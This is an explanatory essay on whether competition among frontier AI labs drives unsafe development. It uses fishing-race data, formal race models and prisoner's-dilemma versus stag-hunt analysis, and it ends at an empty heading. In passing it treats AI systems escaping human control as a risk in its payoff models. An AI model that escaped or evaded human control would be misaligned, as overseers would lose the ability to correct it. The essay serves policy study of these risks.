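# Competition among frontier AI labs as a structural cause of unsafe development

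## The claim that competition, not character, makes AI development unsafe

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. Many people inside them also believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, will gain far more than anyone who comes later. A common argument is that the race to build AGI first pushes labs to cut back on safety, whoever runs them, and that rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, pushes governments the same way.

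Social scientists would call this a structural explanation, because it places the cause in incentives and constraints that all the competitors share. If it is right, putting different people in charge of the same companies will lead to similar safety shortcuts as long as the competition continues, and removing the competition should make the shortcuts rarer even if the same people stay in charge. Nobody can assign chief executives to AI labs at random, so the evidence will always be indirect. But outsiders can watch whether a lab with conscientious leaders stays more careful than its rivals for years, as it should if character determines safety, or drifts toward their practices, as it should if competition does.

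### What counts as unsafe development

The most obvious shortcut is to spend less time on testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, points to a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. A lab can also weaken an effective safeguard because it slows the product down or makes the product look worse than a competitor's. Or it can release a model before anyone understands it well enough.

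A fourth kind of unsafe development is improving models faster than researchers learn to understand them, which a lab may do even if it runs every test it planned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises this worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors, and Amodei fears that this process, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

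None of these things alone shows that competition is to blame. A lab might release early because it honestly judged the risk to be small. To support the structural claim, the evidence must show that the lab accepts more risk than it would if its rivals took the same care.

The claim also has to specify which kind of safety it means, because competition can encourage some kinds. Customers drop a product that embarrasses them or loses their data, so a company that wants to win will spend money preventing that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety. According to the paper, companies neglect rare catastrophes and the forward-looking research needed to prevent them. Buyers seldom see that research, and most of its benefit goes to people who never paid for the product.

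### The race to fish

Commercial fishing illustrates the argument, and the data on it are better than the data on AI development. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) reports that the fatality rate in American fishing is about thirty times the average for all industries. For years many American fisheries limited the whole fleet's catch but gave no captain a right to a particular share, so captains competed for the fish. They sailed in bad weather, overloaded their boats, put off repairs and worked without enough sleep.

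Suppose two boats share a catch limit of 100 tons, and a storm is blowing on opening day. If both captains wait, or both sail, each lands 50 tons. If only one sails, that boat lands 80 tons and the other gets the remaining 20. Each captain considers the danger of sailing in the storm as bad as losing 10 tons of fish. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Each cell shows what the outcome is worth to each captain, in tons, after subtracting 10 for a captain who sails in the storm.

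| | B waits | B sails |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **A sails** | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

The boat that goes out early lands 80 tons instead of 50, a first-mover advantage. The extra 30 tons come out of the other boat's catch. Economists call this loss an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who made the decision. Waiting for calm water is safer but means a smaller catch, so the captains face a speed–safety trade-off.

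Captain A does better by sailing whether B waits (70 tons against 50) or sails (40 against 20). The same holds for B, so both sail into the storm. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. It is also a collective action problem, because each captain gets 40 tons when both would have preferred the 50 they could each get by waiting together.

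The 10 tons in this example reflects the captain's character. A more cautious captain might count the storm as a loss of 20 tons and would still sail. Only someone who counts it as a loss of more than 30 tons would stay in port. Character therefore still matters, but the race determines how unusual a captain has to be before it changes the decision. A captain who stays in port also lands 20 tons season after season and may end up selling the boat to someone bolder, in which case competition selects who the captains are as well as putting pressure on them.

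If the rules instead gave each captain the right to 50 tons, to be caught at any time, sailing into the storm would gain no extra fish and would still be dangerous. Sailing would be worth 40 and waiting 50, so the same two captains would stay home.

American regulators made roughly this change when they introduced individual quotas, also called catch shares. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz studied one case, the West Coast sablefish fishery, in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016). Fishing on the windiest days fell by 79 percent, according to the University of Washington's *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* (2016), and the rate of Coast Guard safety incidents fell by 87 percent, according to NOAA Fisheries' announcement under the same title. *A Safer Catch?* extended the work to eight fisheries and compared them with similar ones whose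 rules had not changed much. Risk-taking generally fell, but by widely varying amounts. It fell more where the new rules lengthened the season more, which depended partly on how intense the race to fish had been before.

Pfeiffer and colleagues recount that before these studies, fisheries scientists tended to blame the race on shortsightedness and greed, while economists blamed insecure property rights. The quota results support the economists' explanation, but I expect less of the lesson to carry over to AI than such a neat example suggests.

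Crews that sail into a storm mainly risk their own lives, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public, who had no say in the decision. The regulators also had the authority to divide up the fish, but no one has yet found a comparable way to divide up the rewards of AGI.

### Greed, recklessness, dishonesty, and three versions of the claim

Some people blame unsafe AI development on the character of lab leaders. They may think the leaders are greedy, and put money or power ahead of other people's safety; reckless, and underrate the danger or don't mind it; or dishonest, and conceal what they know or issue warnings they don't believe. In each case, the natural remedy is to replace or punish the people responsible.

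The structural claim can hold even if AI executives have these faults, provided that ordinary ambition would be enough without them, as it is for the two captains. Some structural causes, however, don't involve competition. A lab with no rivals would still have a reason to skimp on tests whose benefits go to outsiders. If such a lab were just as careless as the present ones, this externality, rather than the race, would explain the carelessness.

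People who blame competition may be making claims of very different strength. The weakest is that competition adds some pressure, which is compatible with character mattering more. A few well-documented cases in which a rival's progress changed a safety decision would establish this claim.

If competition is the main cause of unsafe development, removing the race would prevent more shortcuts than replacing the leaders would. This is much harder to show than that competition is a cause. If a shortcut requires both a reckless leader and a close rival, removing either one prevents it, and there is no obvious way to divide the responsibility between them. Even formal models have this problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found that the share of the danger explained by competition depends on which cause one removes first.

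The strongest version of the claim is that competition makes unsafe development inevitable, and that no lab or government could act otherwise. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, sooner or later someone will. One working agreement, or one lab that held back and survived, would be strong evidence against inevitability. Competition can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy prematurely, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

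One can accept that competition does serious harm without accepting that it makes unsafe development inevitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what markets reward. Evidence that competition adds some pressure is fairly easy to find, and a company that treats it as evidence of inevitability gives itself an excuse for not trying to develop AI safely.

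### Where the idea comes from

The best-known popular statement of the general idea is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses Moloch, the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", as a name for systems that all their participants dislike but cannot stop. His fourteen examples include arms races, sweatshops and fish farmers who pollute the lake they share.

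Most examples of harmful competition follow one pattern. People competing over one thing get a chance to gain ground by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it prosper, while the rest drop out. Once everyone left has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. For example, a factory owner who would like to pay better wages can't do so if cheaper rivals would then put the factory out of business.

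Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already forced people everywhere to sacrifice the other things they value. Spare resources let people do things that don't help them win. Physical limits make some sacrifices useless. Markets and elections often reward giving people what they want, and people can coordinate through laws, customs and institutions. Alexander fears that new technology weakens the first three protections and leaves coordination as the main one. How strongly competition pushes AI labs is therefore an empirical question. A company with money in reserve and loyal customers can take some precautions that a company close to failure cannot.

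Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) established the idea in AI policy with *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, when someone uses a system unethically or maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this focused attention on the last step in a long chain of causes. They added a structural perspective, examining how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

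Someone worried about misuse wants to stop a malicious user, and someone worried about accidents wants a more careful engineer. The structural perspective starts from the premise that, in many situations, changing one person's behavior would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

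The main example for this claim is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The case clearly shows a safeguard weakened partly because of rivalry. It is weaker evidence that competition was the main cause, since career worries inside the company also gave engineers a reason to switch the brake off, and no one can say whether another team would have left it on.

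The crash also fits more than one category, since it was an accident with a partly structural cause, and many people would call it negligence as well. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, remarked that "structural" tends to suggest that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. But competitive pressure can help cause an accident without excusing anyone, and whether it does excuse them is a separate moral question. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also did not treat structural pressures as inescapable. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases in which rival countries contained a dangerous technology, at least for a while.

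### Leaders who warn and build

In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher reports that many students, once they understand the argument that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, ask why anyone is still building it. The question is harder to dismiss when the people building it share the worry. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress. Ben Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Later that month, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to act together and warned that the technology could outpace human control, according to Compton and Lachter (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, but their companies kept building it. Ruth Umoh (2026)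 wrote in the headline of *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that they fear the race they are trying to win.

On the structural view, a company that stopped alone would lose its position and leave most of the danger in place. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, likewise describes intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The economist Wioletta Dziuda, who co-authored a formal model of the race, argues in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

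David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show their warnings to be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a sincere leader caught in a race would refuse it, and so would a cynical one who wanted the government to hold back competitors. A better test would be whether a leader accepts a binding rule that burdens their own company as much as the others.

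Amodei's essay contains a third answer, which has less to do with rivals. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and thinks that not building it would deprive people of those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Someone who believes that can warn about the dangers and keep building without contradiction. The hope of cures explains why Amodei builds AI at all, but not why Anthropic would build it faster than its chief executive thinks wise. Amodei's plan makes limits on speed depend on coordination with other companies, and competition matters most in explaining that difference in pace.

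## Why a race leads developers to spend less on safety

AI developers can choose how much care to take, whereas the two fishing captains could only sail or wait. A disaster caused by one developer may also ruin its careful rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both features in a short model that later researchers have repeatedly extended.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a single number for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

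A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, including those that had no part in it. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have a high e even toward a rival it admires.

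### How a close follower limits the leader's safety

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by an amount Δ (delta) and chooses safety level s. The follower can overtake only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ. If it goes just below that level, its AI works with probability almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets 1 − e when it does, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.

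The follower undercuts if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can hold is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the follower's options have these values:

| Leader's safety level | Undercutting | Letting the leader win, e = 0.5 | Letting the leader win, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
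| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

When e is 0.5, undercutting becomes worthwhile once the leader's safety level exceeds 0.4. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. When e is 1, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues state the limit of Δ/e without writing out this comparison, but it follows from their payoffs. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same limit as a special case of a more general model. They also calculate that the follower chooses a safety level of 0.2 when e is 0.5. At that point the two teams' scores are equal, and the follower gains nothing by cutting safety further.

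Real teams might reach this point gradually. The follower cuts its precautions enough to take the lead, the other team cuts its own to regain it, and they continue until the follower no longer gains from another cut. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

In both examples the leader still wins, but the follower makes the leader's AI more dangerous by being close behind. If the leader were 0.5 ahead of the same rival, with e at 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win. Outsiders could check the formula's prediction that a leading lab will become less careful as its rivals close in, even if the same people run it throughout.

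### Enmity, and what rivals know about each other

If enmity is zero, the leader takes full precautions however close the follower is. Competition causes a disaster in this model only if the competitors care who wins. Enmity depends partly on the situation, such as how much money the loser forfeits, and partly on attitudes. It is low for an executive who believes that a rival would use AGI about as well as anyone, and high for one who thinks the rival would become a tyrant. An executive's character can therefore affect safety even though the model includes no greedy or reckless people. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, similarly finds that if rivals are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up.

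To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, skill matters more than skimping. They then compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

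| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, more enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take large risks in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to win a five-way race.

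A race is safest when the competitors don't know their own strength. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states in this position are reluctant to cut corners because they can't tell whether it would help them. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong and takes risks if it is weak. A bad outcome therefore requires a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. When µ is large, this happens much more often than all the teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can be an information hazard, which is true information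 that causes harm when it becomes known. As their paper acknowledges, however, openness is safer than secrecy when enmity and µ are both low (last row of the table).

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the hazard also depends on how much luck the race involves. In the original model, the highest score always wins. They give the team that is behind some chance of winning, which shrinks as the gap grows, and use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly the gap affects that chance. When decisiveness is low, skimping on safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so teams take few risks. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6, a level at which a team 0.2 ahead wins about 77 percent of the time. Even if the leader is certain to win, the formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of information,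 so openness does little harm in that example. The online forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* also traces the safety race in a simple two-player model to unrealistic assumptions and rebuilds the model without some of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results, which are about states, with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing, but the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a state can hurry when it can't see its rival's capabilities and wrongly believes it is losing. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the Americans mainly responded by building more missiles, and the researchers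 chose the case to illustrate their theory.

In both models each side chooses its level of care only once, so neither can respond to the other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing at any time. If the danger of going further eventually outweighs the profit, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, the race ends at a predictable limit, because a firm that stops knows its rival will stop too. If they learn after a long delay, they may race until disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), published a month later, they found that hidden progress also makes it harder to sustain a slower pace, because a firm that can conceal its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

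Evidence that a rival has slowed down can help end a race, but in practice it may be hard to provide without also revealing something about the rival's strength, which can start a race. This is because inspectors who confirm that a lab has slowed down will usually learn how advanced its work is.

### Splitting an industry among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

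A much simpler contest, invented here for illustration, shows why. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on speed. The probability that the winner's AGI works equals the fraction of its budget that it spent on safety, and a firm gains only if it wins and its AGI works. In equilibrium, each of N firms spends a fraction (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its budget on speed. A firm with no rivals can put almost everything into safety. Each firm spends a third of its budget on speed when there are two firms, and 44 percent when there are five.

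When a firm moves money from safety to speed, it raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, but it also raises the risk of disaster if it wins. With more competitors, the firm's rivals hold more of the total chance of winning, so it can gain more by speeding up. Its own precautions also matter less to it, because it will probably lose.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect to be worse off when AGI arrives. For example, five equal firms might face a 40 percent risk of doom, in which each would lose 100. If doom doesn't happen, the winner gains 100. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize that has a 60 percent chance of existing, so it expects to gain 12 from the prize and lose 40 from doom. All five would rather that nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out alone would give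 up the 12 and, if its exit had little effect on the risk, still expect to lose about 40. Dziuda's remark that firms "may as well participate" describes this situation. With two firms and a 20 percent risk, each would expect to gain 40 and lose 20, so both would want AGI to arrive.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the same cutoff in the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that when there are fewer competitors, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend more on it as well as on new capabilities. The researchers draw policy conclusions from this, including support for consolidation in some circumstances.

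New AI companies attract new investment as well as taking chips and researchers from existing ones, so Gan gives each lab its own computing power and keeps it constant as labs enter. In Gan's main scenario, going from two labs to three raises the share of computing power that each devotes to capability research from 11 to 50 percent, and the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent.

That calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down when another one enters, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. The direction of these results is more meaningful than their size, because Gan fitted the model to a 75 percent risk for three labs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

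### When a third competitor makes the race safer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players a year before *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with two co-authors. In the 2025 model, every player develops its own version of a technology and decides how loosely to restrict it. A looser version is stronger and more likely to win a prize. But if any player crosses a danger threshold, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

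A player that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax its restrictions to that rival's level without adding any danger, and doing so makes it more likely to win. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally loose. How loose they can safely agree to be depends only on the player that most wants to win relative to its fear of catastrophe, which Polborn calls the most reckless player. If that player would gain by loosening further, the others' caution cannot keep restrictions at the agreed level.

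This result implies that replacing the most reckless leader could make everyone safer, but replacing a careful leader with an even more careful one would change nothing. Leaders' character stops mattering only if the contest is so decisive that anyone who values the prize at all cuts safety as far as possible.

In Polborn's example, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, and the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize. If a player 10 percent stronger than a rival has 1.3 times the rival's odds of winning, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent with two players and 6.1 percent with three. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by 17, the risk with two players is 42 percent, even though neither player values the prize more.

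Polborn's formula overstates how much extra players reduce risk, because it checks only whether a player would gain from a small reduction in safety. For ten players in the more decisive contest, it gives a risk of 21 percent. But at that level, one player could add about three percentage points of risk and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 84 percent, which is worthwhile even for this small prize. Ruling out such jumps puts the risk at about 34 percent, which in this example is still lower than with two players.

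The models' results differ mainly because a developer's carelessness does harm under different conditions in each. In Polborn's model, a player that becomes less careful than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins. That danger does not shrink as more players join, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", but the benefit does, because a small improvement is less likely to beat a larger field. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the simple budget contest above, a developer's carelessness does harm only if that developer wins. A developer with more rivals is less likely to win, so the expected harm from its carelessness falls faster than the benefit.

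Resources matter too. Restrictions in Polborn's model cost nothing except strength, so there is no safety budget for additional firms to divide.

Several companies already sell frontier models, and a company in second place can still release a dangerous one. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the present industry in that respect. But safety research also needs staff and computing power, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, and that is a reason to expect a larger number of firms to be worse for safety.

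Competitors do not necessarily become more careful when all of them can cause harm. In one version of the race modeled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more, because part of the benefit from a state's care then comes when its rival wins, and that benefit is worth less to the state. Polborn's result holds only when the least careful competitor alone determines the danger.

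This result also applies only to the safest equilibrium, and only when the prize is worth no more than avoiding the catastrophe. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if everyone else has dropped their restrictions, one careful player prevents nothing and gives up its chance of winning. Polborn expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium, but this may be harder with more players. In Polborn's model too, a single developer is safer than two, so the theory gives much stronger support to the claim that having a rival reduces safety than to the claim that every additional rival reduces it further.

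### Does safety really slow developers down?

All these models include some trade-off between speed and safety. Without it, a developer could be both the fastest and the most careful. Yet some safety work makes products better. Training models on human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop, made chatbots much better at following instructions, which customers also wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the benefits of reliable systems as one reason competition need not reduce safety, but does not estimate how strong those benefits are. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* treats safety and research progress as complements, so investing in one makes the other more valuable, but it keeps a trade-off between safety and performance.

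Suppose that in the two-team race, the first 0.3 of precautions does not slow a team down, because these precautions also improve the product. The follower then gains nothing by dropping below 0.3. The leader, which is 0.2 ahead, can hold its safety at 0.5 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster falls to 50 percent in both examples, from 60 percent when e is 0.5 and from 80 percent when e is 1.

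Precautions that pay for themselves therefore set a minimum level of safety, which helps most where enmity between developers is greatest. Above that minimum, the race still leads developers to spend less on safety. A sensible company would take these precautions anyway, so the trade-off concerns the additional care that customers won't reward. That probably includes much of the research on preventing rare catastrophes, which buyers seldom see.

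Better safety methods can also encourage developers to go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But speeding up now adds less risk, so they raise capability research's share of computing power from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. The improvement is still worth having, but the race cancels about a quarter of it.

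Gan also tests a rule that makes every lab devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent. The labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls to about 54 percent. This response is probably too extreme, because it leaves no computing power for serving customers. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs, but real companies need it to pay for the race.

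## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who argue that AI developers cannot slow down often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two fishing captains were in this position, so an agreement to wait would have failed without a fine or other penalty to enforce it.

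A stag hunt is a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect otherwise. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, because in either case a hunter who switched alone would do worse.

An agreement to limit AI would need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating even if the other complies, but in a stag hunt each side would need only assurance that the other is also holding back. Careful people can end up racing in either game, so the claim that competition is a structural cause of unsafe development holds in both. The stronger claim that unsafe development is inevitable would be false in a stag hunt, because the same people with the same interests could also settle on restraint.

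The labs' haste does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), AI researcher Katja Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She compares the labs to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' behavior is a poor reason for a city to do the same.

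### How dangerous AI must be before a pause can hold

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a game in which two sides each choose to build superintelligent AI or to pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If the side that builds first keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. With probability q, it loses control and both sides get D, a large negative payoff that represents doom. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, so W and −W average out to 0 and each side's expected payoff is qD. The cells show the payoff to the side choosing the row.

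| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − q)W + qD |
| **Build** | (1 − q)W + qD | qD |

If the rival builds, building is better by (1 − q)W, since pausing gives up the chance of winning and leaves the danger as it was. If the rival pauses, building pays only when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss from doom. The two amounts are equal at the crossover

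q* = W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of doom is below a threshold, q*, and a stag hunt when it is above. If doom is as bad as winning is good, q* is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if 99 times as bad.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 and doom costs 90, so that the crossover is 10 percent:

| Outcome for one side | q = 5% | q = 20% |
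|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, a side that trusts its rival to pause still gains 5 by building, but at 20 percent it would lose 10.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. He reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but whoever builds a controllable superintelligence first has already won, and the loser can't retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The formula puts the crossover that high only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because the crossover depends on what happens when the rival pauses, and a side can lose only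 if its rival builds.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows how an arms race can stop being a prisoner's dilemma when building might destroy both players. The example starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which building uses 1 unit and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that any building destroys both players' 10 units. The expected payoff is now −1 for building alone, −6 for building together and −10 for pausing while the other builds, compared with 0 if both pause, so each player does best by doing whatever the other does. With these payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of destruction passes 45 percent. Above 90 percent, each player does better by pausing even if the other builds, because the chance of surviving is too small to justify the 1 unit that building uses.

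Nobody can measure W or D, and people inside the labs may value winning more than the public does. Grace pointed out in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. A commenter under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* added that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. These motives raise W and therefore the crossover. Two executives could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if nearly everyone else would prefer that neither of them build the technology.

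A government that wants only to survive has the opposite values. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models the United States and China as defensive states, which would build superintelligence to avoid being at a rival's mercy, not to dominate anyone. Such a state gains nothing from winning that it wouldn't also have if neither country built it. W for building alone in the table above is then 0, and so is the crossover, so any risk at all makes the game a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman count war and the collapse of democracy at home among those risks, as well as loss of control. Their conclusion depends on the assumption about motives, because a state that hoped to use superintelligence to reorder the world would have a large W. They take that assumption from the advocates of racing in order to criticize them on their own terms.

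### How much trust a pause requires

Passing the crossover makes restraint stable once both sides expect it, but neither side knows for certain what the other will do. If t is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is the better choice in the essay's model only when

t > (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts q at 11 percent, just above the crossover, needs to be 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At a q of 20 percent it needs to be 44 percent confident, and at 50 percent only 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman also argue, without numbers, that the worse racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence a side needs to hold back.

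Ash's worry about losing also matters here. If being beaten were three times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would stay at 10 percent, but the confidence needed when q is 20 percent would rise from 44 to 62 percent. Fear of a rival's victory therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make cooperation in the stag hunt much harder.

Extra competitors have a similar effect. When q is 20 percent, a lab that thinks its only rival is 80 percent likely to pause should also pause. If the lab instead has four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is 41 percent, and building becomes slightly better than pausing.

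Katzke and Futerman illustrate how expectations can override a shared interest in survival. In their example, the United States believes that its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, whether or not China keeps control of it. A government that wants only to survive will build, since 10 percent is less than 20. If it came to believe that the chance of China building was 5 percent, it would decide not to build, although the technology would be no safer.

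### Choosing a pace instead of a pause

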